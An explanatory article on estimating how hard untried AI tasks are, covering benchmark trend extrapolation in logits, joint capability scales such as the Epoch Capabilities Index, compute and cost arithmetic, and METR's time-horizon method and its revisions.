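# Estimating how hard untried AI tasks are: benchmark trends for near tasks, engineering analysis for distant ones

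## What it means to estimate the difficulty of a task nobody has done

Estimating the difficulty of an untried AI task means estimating how much time, money, computing or skilled labour people will need before an AI system does it for the first time. An estimate is of little use unless the estimator specifies which of these it covers. The tasks range from scoring a few more points on an exam to automating whole professions.

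Tasks that no AI has done differ widely in how much evidence is available for estimating their difficulty. Someone asking when the best score on a benchmark will rise from 60% to 80% has a current score, a record of past change and an agreed test of success. Someone asking what it would take to build a system that automates most scientific research has almost none of these.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The state of the art is the best score any system has reached so far. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, reports that the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Human experts score around 90%.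 A straight line through the two model scores rises about 14.5 percentage points a year, so going from 60% to 80% would take nearly 17 months.

The same line would have reached 100% about a year after GPT-4. Instead, the leading models bunched within a few points of each other in the high 80s. MMLU had become saturated, meaning that scores were so near the maximum that it no longer separated systems well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) attributes the speed of saturation to the limited range of difficulty that any one benchmark covers. Forecasters therefore often have only a short record to work from. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* suggests that scores may still have room to rise on very long software projects, such as writing a C compiler as good as the ones programmers commonly use.

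Forecasters have much less evidence to work from on the research question. Sarma and colleagues describe research automation as novel science at or above the level of human experts, from forming a hypothesis to designing and running the experiments. No percentage measures how much of that AI can do. Forecasters often treat research automation as one route to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. With targets this large, the wording alone can change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median AI researcher gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but put the same odds on the full automation of labour only by 2116. Some of that 69-year gap is reasonable, because automating labour also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but adoption is unlikely to explain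 all of it.

Inside access to an AI company does not settle the matter either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied in autumn 2026 how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concedes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the judgement. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate as progress at about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate considered unsurprising. The speed-up also does not measure how much of the research AI could do by itself.

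### Four things people call difficulty

When people call an AI task difficult, they may mean that it takes a skilled human a long time. METR bases its time horizons on this sense of difficulty. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these time horizons in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, considers this measure the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

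Calling a task difficult can also mean that a given AI is likely to fail at it. The time a human needs for the task is only a rough guide to that likelihood. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns that a model that solves a hacking problem rated at 40 minutes of human time may still fail at some problems with shorter ratings.

Another part of a task's difficulty is the cost of running an AI that can do it. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long jobs at a computer's command line, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra used an average of $101 of computing on tasks it solved and $664 on tasks it did not. For every tested model, between 83% and 99% of the spending went on tasks it never solved, so an estimate based only on solved tasks would leave out most of the cost.

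The last sense of difficulty is the research and computing needed before any AI can do the task at all. Forecasters want to estimate this, and "task difficulty" here means the resources (time, money, computing or skilled labour) used before a task is first done. Developers spend these resources once, whereas running the resulting system takes further resources with every use.

The four can differ widely, as they did with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the company's puzzlement at the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Anyone ranking the two tasks by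 human effort would have rated the conjecture harder.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested it with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it each task and manages what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
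|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep | maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Standard | medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| Provider adapter: preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories | maximum | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the adapter, Astra scored far higher on the same games for a third less money. Lowering the reasoning effort nearly doubled the cost under the standard harness, because Astra then needed more moves to get through a game. These costs exclude what OpenAI spent on research and training before Astra existed, which is the figure a forecaster most needed at the start of the year to estimate what it would take to beat the games.

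The case also complicates the benchmark question. A change of harness, without a new model, took ARC-AGI-3 scores from 60% to 80%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness, which seems only half right, since Astra's 62.7% was itself a record. By December the best score depended on the entry rules. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the provider adapter, and 72.56% for the winner of the benchmark's open competition, whose winning programs anyone can run offline. So even when a question has an agreed test, the forecaster also has to specify the set-up in advance.

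### Near and distant tasks

A task is near if current systems already score measurably above zero on it, and distant if they cannot do it at all or no meaningful score exists for it. The two kinds of task need different methods. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) suggests extending past trends for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, and estimating the difficulty of other tasks from the resources they require.

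A task's distance is measured from what AI can do now, and doesn't directly indicate when AI will be able to do the task. In July 2026, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past level one of one ARC-AGI-3 game, so by that measure levels two to six were distant tasks. But with two settings switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

Research automation could conceivably go the same way, if more slowly. Designing a good test for AI systems is an ordinary part of AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to do this, its staff judged none of the designs useful. On that evidence, the task was still distant in November 2026. Ten days before the article appeared, Lifland and colleagues had forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if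 nobody deliberately slowed progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The forecast is open to doubt, but a task can be distant and still be expected next year.

### Who needs the estimates

Governments need such estimates because many of their preparations take longer than a new AI model takes to appear. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and portable benefits need years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for job losses to start them will be late. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if dangerous abilities are close, but may mostly burden small firms and open-source developers if those abilities are far off. In 2024 wargames, participants' advice changed dramatically depending on how they defined advanced AI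 and how much lead time they thought they had.

A research funder faces a similar choice. One who believes that more computing power and modest improvements will soon produce human-level systems has reason to fund safety research now, while one who expects today's methods to stall before reaching that level has reason to fund a wider range of approaches.

Regulators can build an estimate of a task's difficulty into a rule. For example, they can decide which systems to scrutinize by setting a threshold in training computing, which they can observe more easily than ability. Sarma and colleagues call such thresholds crude because the same amount of computing does not always produce the same ability, and developers can aim to stay just under the threshold. Still, whoever sets the threshold has guessed, perhaps without noticing, how much computing a worrying task requires.

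### Orders of magnitude

The unit in such thresholds is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training a leading model takes so many FLOPs that the number is hard to read when written out in full, so forecasters use logarithmic scales.

On a logarithmic scale, equal steps multiply by the same amount (10, 100, 1,000) rather than add the same amount (10, 20, 30). Each tenfold step is one order of magnitude, and the small raised figure in a number like 10²⁴ counts the steps, so 10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Two such numbers can be multiplied by adding their raised figures. Erdil, for instance, estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, or 10⁹. Fifteen plus nine is twenty-four, so thirty years of brain activity comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP.

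Costs can also need a logarithmic scale. Running all of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* costs about $285 with the cheapest model tested and about $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, slightly more than 100 times as much. On a linear scale one metre wide, with Astra at the right-hand edge, the cheapest model would sit about nine millimetres from the left.

Logarithmic scales also suit things that grow by multiplication. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Growth at a steady rate makes an ever steeper curve on an ordinary chart but a straight line on a logarithmic one. At fourfold a year, computing grows by one order of magnitude in about 20 months, and at sixfold, in a little over 15.

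The choice of scale matters most when a forecaster is very unsure. Suppose a forecaster thinks a task will take between 10²⁴ and 10³⁰ FLOP. The ordinary midpoint is about 5 × 10²⁹, which is half the maximum but 500,000 times the minimum. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is 10²⁷, which is a thousand times the minimum and a thousandth of the maximum. That is much closer to what "somewhere in between" means to someone who is unsure of the order of magnitude.

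However, equal steps on the chart are not always equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 software tasks and found that progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, measured by how long they take people, was much easier for AI than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold steps.

### Four ways to make an estimate

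The most familiar approach is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to predict future values. The measurements can be scores on one benchmark, as in the MMLU example, or time horizons, or scores on a capability scale that combines many benchmarks into one number per model.

Where there is no trend to extend, a forecaster can choose the smallest and largest amounts of resources the task could plausibly require and give every order of magnitude between them the same probability. Statisticians call this starting belief a log-uniform prior. If the range covers 20 orders of magnitude and developers are about to work through three of them, the chance that they succeed along the way is 3 in 20.

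Another approach starts from the human brain, which already does many things that no AI can. The forecaster uses the amount of computing the brain does and the amount of experience it learns from to estimate what resources might be enough to build a machine that does the same things. The forecaster then estimates when developers will be able to afford those resources.

In exploratory engineering, people use current science to design a machine that nobody can build yet. They then use the design to learn whether the machine is possible and what building it would require.

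## Extending the trend in benchmark scores

A straight line through the MMLU scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 passes 115%, an impossible score, within two years of GPT-4. Forecasters avoid this by fitting a curve that flattens near the maximum score. Such a curve through the same two scores predicts about 93% one year after GPT-4 and between 96% and 97% after two years. The line and the curve take about equally long to rise from 60% to 80%. The choice between them matters most when scores are very high or very low, as they are at first on the hardest new benchmarks.

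Extrapolators argue that progress looks close to steady when measured on the right scale. If so, a forecaster can predict roughly when models will reach a given score without knowing how the next model will work.

### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

The tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty. When models can do only the easiest few, an improvement adds little to the score because few tasks are just beyond their ability. Many tasks are of middling difficulty, so the same improvement adds much more once models reach them. Near the top, gains slow again because only the hardest tasks remain, along with any whose answer key is wrong. A chart of score against ability is therefore S-shaped, and so is a chart of score against time if ability grows steadily.

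Forecasters usually draw this S as a logistic curve, mainly because it is simple to straighten. They replace each score p with its logit, ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. At 50% the ratio is 1 and the logit is 0, at 80% the ratio is 4 and the logit is 1.39, and at 20% the logit is −1.39. On this scale a logistic curve becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend.

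Logits change which gains count as large. Going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, nearly as big as the 0.81 step from 10% to 20%. Going from 10% to 12% also adds two percentage points but is a step of only 0.20. On this scale, a gain is large if it doubles a low success rate or halves a low failure rate.

Suppose the best score on some benchmark is 5% and rises by 1.5 logits a year. The logit of 5% is −2.94, so after a year it is −1.44, which converts back to 19%. A second forecaster sees the same first year and draws a straight line through the percentages:

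| Method | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain in logits | 5% | 19% | 51% | 83% |
| Straight line through the first year's gain | 5% | 19% | 33% | 47% |

By the third year they are 36 points apart, although they agree about everything that has happened so far.

The same curve can also be used to estimate how long the last points of a benchmark score take to gain. A rise from 80% to 90% is 0.81 logits, the same as from 10% to 20%, so at 1.5 logits a year it takes about six and a half months. The ten points from 45% to 55% take a little over three months, and the nine points from 90% to 99% take 19 months. Someone who counts percentage points could easily mistake the slower gains near the top for a slowdown in AI progress.

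Raw scores often need a correction first. A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on a test with four options per question, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. The usual correction is to subtract the guessing rate from the score and divide by the gap between the guessing rate and the highest attainable score. On a four-option test with no errors in the key, 43% becomes 24%. A score of 100% has an infinite logit, so the forecaster has to substitute a slightly lower score. The choice matters because 99% has a logit of 4.6 and 99.9% has one of 6.9.

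### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

A benchmark that saturates quickly leaves only a short record of scores, and straightening the curve doesn't lengthen it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, joins many short records into a long one by placing both models and benchmarks on one capability scale.

The researchers assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

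score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is large when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, so scores rise quickly once models reach that level. The more the tasks vary in difficulty, the smaller α is and the more slowly scores rise. The logit of the score is α(C − D), so when capability rises steadily, the logit of each benchmark's score rises in a straight line, at a rate proportional to that benchmark's α.

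Models that have taken more than one test make the joining possible. For example, an easy test and a hard one might both have a slope of 1. An old model has taken only the easy test and scored 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A newer model scored 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, so its capability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 4 units harder than the easy one. A third model that has taken only the hard test, and scored 50%, is 4 units more capable than the old model, although the two have no test in common.

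With real data the links never agree perfectly, so a computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing all the scores. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out any model with three scores or fewer. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, so they had to choose its zero and its unit. They did this by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, has 2.65.

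Among models that set a record when they came out, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that line gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which the paper converts into tasks that take people around 17 weeks.

A forecaster can also convert the trend line into predicted scores on a single benchmark. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 would score about 16%, a model 0.55 units better would score 50%, and a model 1.1 units better would score 84%. This is useful for a new benchmark that only a few models have taken. It will probably underestimate how fast scores will rise, because the researchers suspect that their scale overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Hardly any model had done well on those, so nearly all the data came from the flat bottom of the S-curve.

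The paper tests the method once. The researchers discarded everything after the start of September 2024, extended the line from there and compared it with the following year's results, which were slightly higher than the line predicted. That September, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and models of this kind set every later record in the test year. The researchers picked the date because it was about the worst one available, so the small miss counts in the method's favor, though this is only one test over one year. When they allowed the line to change slope once, the best fit showed capability growing by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after it. A forecaster who kept to the older rate would have fallen a further third of a unit behind every year.

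### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It lists a model only once the model has scores on at least four benchmarks. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year on the index.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how Epoch AI chose to fit separate lines to the two groups. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more data point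 and repeated the process. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on three of the four measures of ability. On any one measure, however, several accelerating curves did about as well. Those curves would give similar forecasts for next spring but very different ones for 2030.

For the second week of November 2026, the trend line from the September data gives a score of about 168, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record-setting model runs from about 164 to 174. That week, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, at the upper end of the interval. The trend line doesn't reach 174 until about April 2027.

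Some of the surplus may come from the index itself. On 4 November Epoch AI changed how it calculates the scores, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra's score as 166, but it was 169 when Fable 5.2 overtook it. If the new calculation raised Fable 5.2's score by the same three points, its score on the old scale would be around 171, still above the line but well inside the interval. The new calculation also replaces scores of 100% with a substitute value, and Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of substitute affects the results.

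Anyone forecasting a particular benchmark may do better with a narrower index. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about five months of progress.

### Computing in place of time

A line drawn against the calendar gives a date and says nothing about what the result will cost. To get a cost, forecasters put training computing on the horizontal axis. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates the two like this:

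C = k ln F + b

F is the number of FLOP in a model's final training run, k measures how much capability increases when F is multiplied by a given factor, and b measures the quality of the algorithms, including everything that lets developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama family. The average value of k was 0.168. They then used k to calculate b for the other models, and found that b rose by about 0.3 a year among record-setting models.

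The cost of a task depends on when developers attempt it. Suppose a task needs a model 0.55 units better than today's best. With today's algorithms, developers would have to multiply the training computing by e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26. If the best existing model took $100 million of computing to train (an invented figure), the new one would take $2.6 billion. But better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Waiting one year would lower the cost to about $450 million, and waiting two would lower it to less than the original $100 million, even if computing itself gets no cheaper.

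Developers have been both increasing training computing and improving algorithms. If training computing grows fivefold a year, the middle of Sarma and colleagues' range, the formula gives 0.27 units a year from computing and 0.30 from algorithms. The sum is close to the measured 0.55, but this is weaker support for the formula than it seems, because b is defined as whatever computing doesn't explain.

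The value of k is uncertain. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama generations, so a gain of 0.55 units could need 98 times the computing at the low end or 16 times at the high end. In the example, that puts the bill between $1.6 billion and nearly $10 billion. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress are even less certain. The computing needed for a fixed capability might barely fall in a year, or it might fall fiftyfold. The dollar figures also cover only the final training run, and exclude failed runs, smaller experiments and salaries.

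Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, applies the same reasoning to the whole field. Epoch AI extended the trends in computing, electric power and data to find what developers would need to keep up the pace until 2030, and judged that they could probably overcome each bottleneck it found. It then projected performance in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

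### The falling price of a score already reached

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that once a model has reached a given benchmark score, the price of reaching that score again falls about 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as faster than for any other transformative technology in history. If long command-line jobs get cheaper as fast as the tests behind the estimate, GPT-6 Astra's $30,581 run of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* would cost about $2,400 a year later and $180 the year after.

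That is a big assumption, because earlier estimates varied widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the price per token, the small chunk of text that AI companies charge for, fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another study, the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set from a competition.

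This is the cost of running a model, not task difficulty, but many practical questions depend on both. If the first AI to do a job costs 100 times what a business would pay, a 13-fold yearly fall in cost would bring it down to that price in a little under two years.

### Why the method works close to the data

A trend line leaves out the causes of rising scores, so it can be trusted only while those causes continue. They probably will for the next year or so. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of next year's progress will depend on chips and data centres that companies have already ordered.

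The tasks also change little from one step to the next. If the best score on a benchmark is 20%, the tasks that will raise it to 30% are only a bit harder than ones models already solve, and there is little reason to expect them to require a new kind of ability. A forecaster can't assume this when the best score is zero, because models haven't yet solved any of the tasks.

AI companies also target the tests. The speed-up that Epoch AI found after reasoning models arrived was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can therefore train on huge numbers of problems. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because companies hadn't trained for those conditions. However, the record for WeirdML is short enough that Epoch AI could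 have missed a real change.

A company that wants a higher score on a well-known benchmark can usually get one by targeting it, which makes scores easier to predict. Epoch AI warns that its index may overrate models whose developers do this. An accurate forecast of the score can therefore still be wrong about the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure.

Progress is uneven even for tasks close to the data. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions a test of keeping track of very long texts on which earlier models had scored below 40% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%. That one model raised the score by at least 1.8 logits, which would be more than a year's progress on a benchmark that gains 1.5 logits a year. Trend forecasts are therefore better at predicting the approximate year when models will reach a given score than the month.

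### An audit of the public record

All these forecasts depend on what companies and testers publish. Costa (2026) planned to forecast AI milestones but decided that the public evidence couldn't support his analysis. He audited the evidence instead in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, which covers 62 AI systems and the measurements available for them up to 12 August 2026.

Costa wanted to relate training compute to METR's time horizons, but only seven of the 62 systems had a figure for both. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample from 2026. Costa argues that a forecaster can't treat these gaps as random, because they reflect what companies choose to disclose.

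This weakens forecasts of cost the most. Benchmark scores, which are plentiful, are enough to forecast a date with Epoch AI's scale, but forecasting a cost requires k. The values of k come entirely from Llama models, which are open-weight, while the leading models are mostly closed. A forecaster who uses a k of 0.168 for the leading models is assuming that computing adds as much capability at OpenAI or Anthropic as it did in Meta's older models, and outsiders have few ways to check that assumption.

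Costa also looked at what happens when a test changes. Seven systems had time horizons under both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's method. A doubling under the old version corresponded to growth of about 2.3-fold under the new one, so a forecaster who joined the two records would see a speed-up caused partly by the change in method. He then compared six systems' scores on MMLU with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. Every system appeared to lose about the same amount on the new test when scores were measured in logits, but not when they were measured in percentage points. This mildly supports using logits, but a comparison of six systems could have detected only a large distortion. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 systems.

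Finally, he objects that the evidence comes from too few sources. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his collection. If METR's tasks or scoring are biased, all 52 results share that bias, and the error bars on a fitted line won't show it.

Costa did the audit alone and chose the systems partly to suit the analysis he had first planned, so the percentages describe his sample, not the whole field. A collection built around time horizons was also bound to draw heavily on METR. Still, his selection probably doesn't explain why computing figures are missing for the 2026 models. Costa asks forecasters to specify which version of a test they mean, what software surrounds the model, and what the budget is for running it, and to try their method on past data before they publish a date.

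## Measuring difficulty in human working time

Any benchmark scored out of 100% eventually saturates. METR avoids this by rating each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then finding the task length at which a model fails half the tasks. Working time has no maximum, so the same scale can include both three-second and thirty-hour tasks, and can cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to those of late 2026.

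A task's difficulty means the resources people must spend before an AI first does it, which is different from the task's length in human hours. The trend in time horizons connects the two. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, a forecaster can count the doublings between today's horizon and the task's length, and convert them into a waiting time. The forecast then depends on the current horizon and its growth rate, and METR knows the growth rate much better than the current horizon.

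### The tasks and the people who did them

METR introduced the method in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software. The shortest 66, which METR wrote so that it could measure models from before 2023, take people between one and 30 seconds. One of these only requires picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 tasks, from a collection called HCAST, take between one minute and 30 hours. In a typical one, which takes 56 minutes, the programmer writes a script that converts data files to another format and has to infer the conversion rules from examples. The last seven, from the RE-Bench benchmark, are machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

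The people METR timed worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. This is an average on a logarithmic scale, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours, not two and a half. On the two longer sets of tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so METR left out nearly half the times.

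None of these people knew the code beforehand, so they took longer than an insider would. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times better. On tasks like those, a model's eight-hour horizon in contractors' time would be roughly 27 to 96 minutes in maintainers' time. METR advises readers to picture a new hire or a freelancer doing the work.

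The models then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a numerical score, METR set the threshold for success at human performance. On RE-Bench, for instance, a model had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gave each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

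### Reading a horizon off the curve

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and σ is the same logistic function as in the capability scale. A computer finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

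Suppose a model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. In logits, those success rates are 1.39 and −1.39. The curve is a straight line when success is in logits and time is on a logarithmic scale, so it crosses zero, which is 50% success, halfway between the two points. The halfway point between 15 and 240 minutes on a logarithmic scale is 60 minutes, because 60 is four times 15 and 240 is four times 60. The model's 50% horizon is therefore one hour. The logit falls by 2.77 while the natural logarithm of time rises by 2.77, so β is 1.

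When β is 1, the odds of success are simply the horizon divided by the task's length:

| Task length in human time | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |

h and β also determine the horizon at any other success rate p, which is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80%, this is h multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), or 15 minutes in the example. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.77 and 1. The example model's 99% horizon would be 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

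The 80% horizon depends partly on how a model does on its hardest tasks. METR (2026) explained in a January note that a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at its hardest tasks, the fitted curve becomes shallower, and the 80% horizon can go down.

The 50% figure can change just as oddly. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed every failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was nine hours instead of 12. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve steepened, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

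A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to solve some of them every time and fail others every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole data set, Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Running a model again on a task it has failed therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

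The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI spends on them. METR reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand separate one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task, because they could be split among a thousand workers.

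### From seven months to under four

To get the doubling time, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. The models range from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The fitted line gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons measured at an 80% success rate double every 204 days, so the choice of success rate makes almost no difference to the doubling time.

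In January 2026 METR changed the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes adding 73 tasks and removing 15, for a total of 228, and revising 53 others, mostly because their instructions or human time estimates needed correcting. The number of tasks of eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again. The doubling time now depended heavily on which years went into the line:

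| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time of about four months that people took from this revision is the 131-day estimate for the period since 2023. Comparing it with the original seven months exaggerates the speed-up, because about half of the difference comes from starting the trend line in 2023 and the other half from changing the tasks. The revision did not change the doubling time for the whole period, partly because METR had to reuse its old measurements for the three earliest models. There is still good evidence of a speed-up, since progress was faster in the later years on both sets of tasks.

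The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering its early end and raising its late end. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, though neither model had changed. Between those two models, the horizon grew 34-fold on the old tasks and 89-fold on the new ones. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was well within the old one's margin of error, but the new estimate for GPT-4 was slightly below the range of error around its old one.

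Short windows give even less stable figures. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024. METR later fitted a trend to both years, including models from the end of 2025, and got 109 days on the same original tasks. Based on the January revision, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable results) made up a large share of computing budgets.

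No such drop had appeared by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is again tenfold a year. By then the revised tasks had also become too easy. In May METR had warned on its chart that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added harder tasks with checkable answers, on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. It also added some tests of judgment, on which the models did worse.

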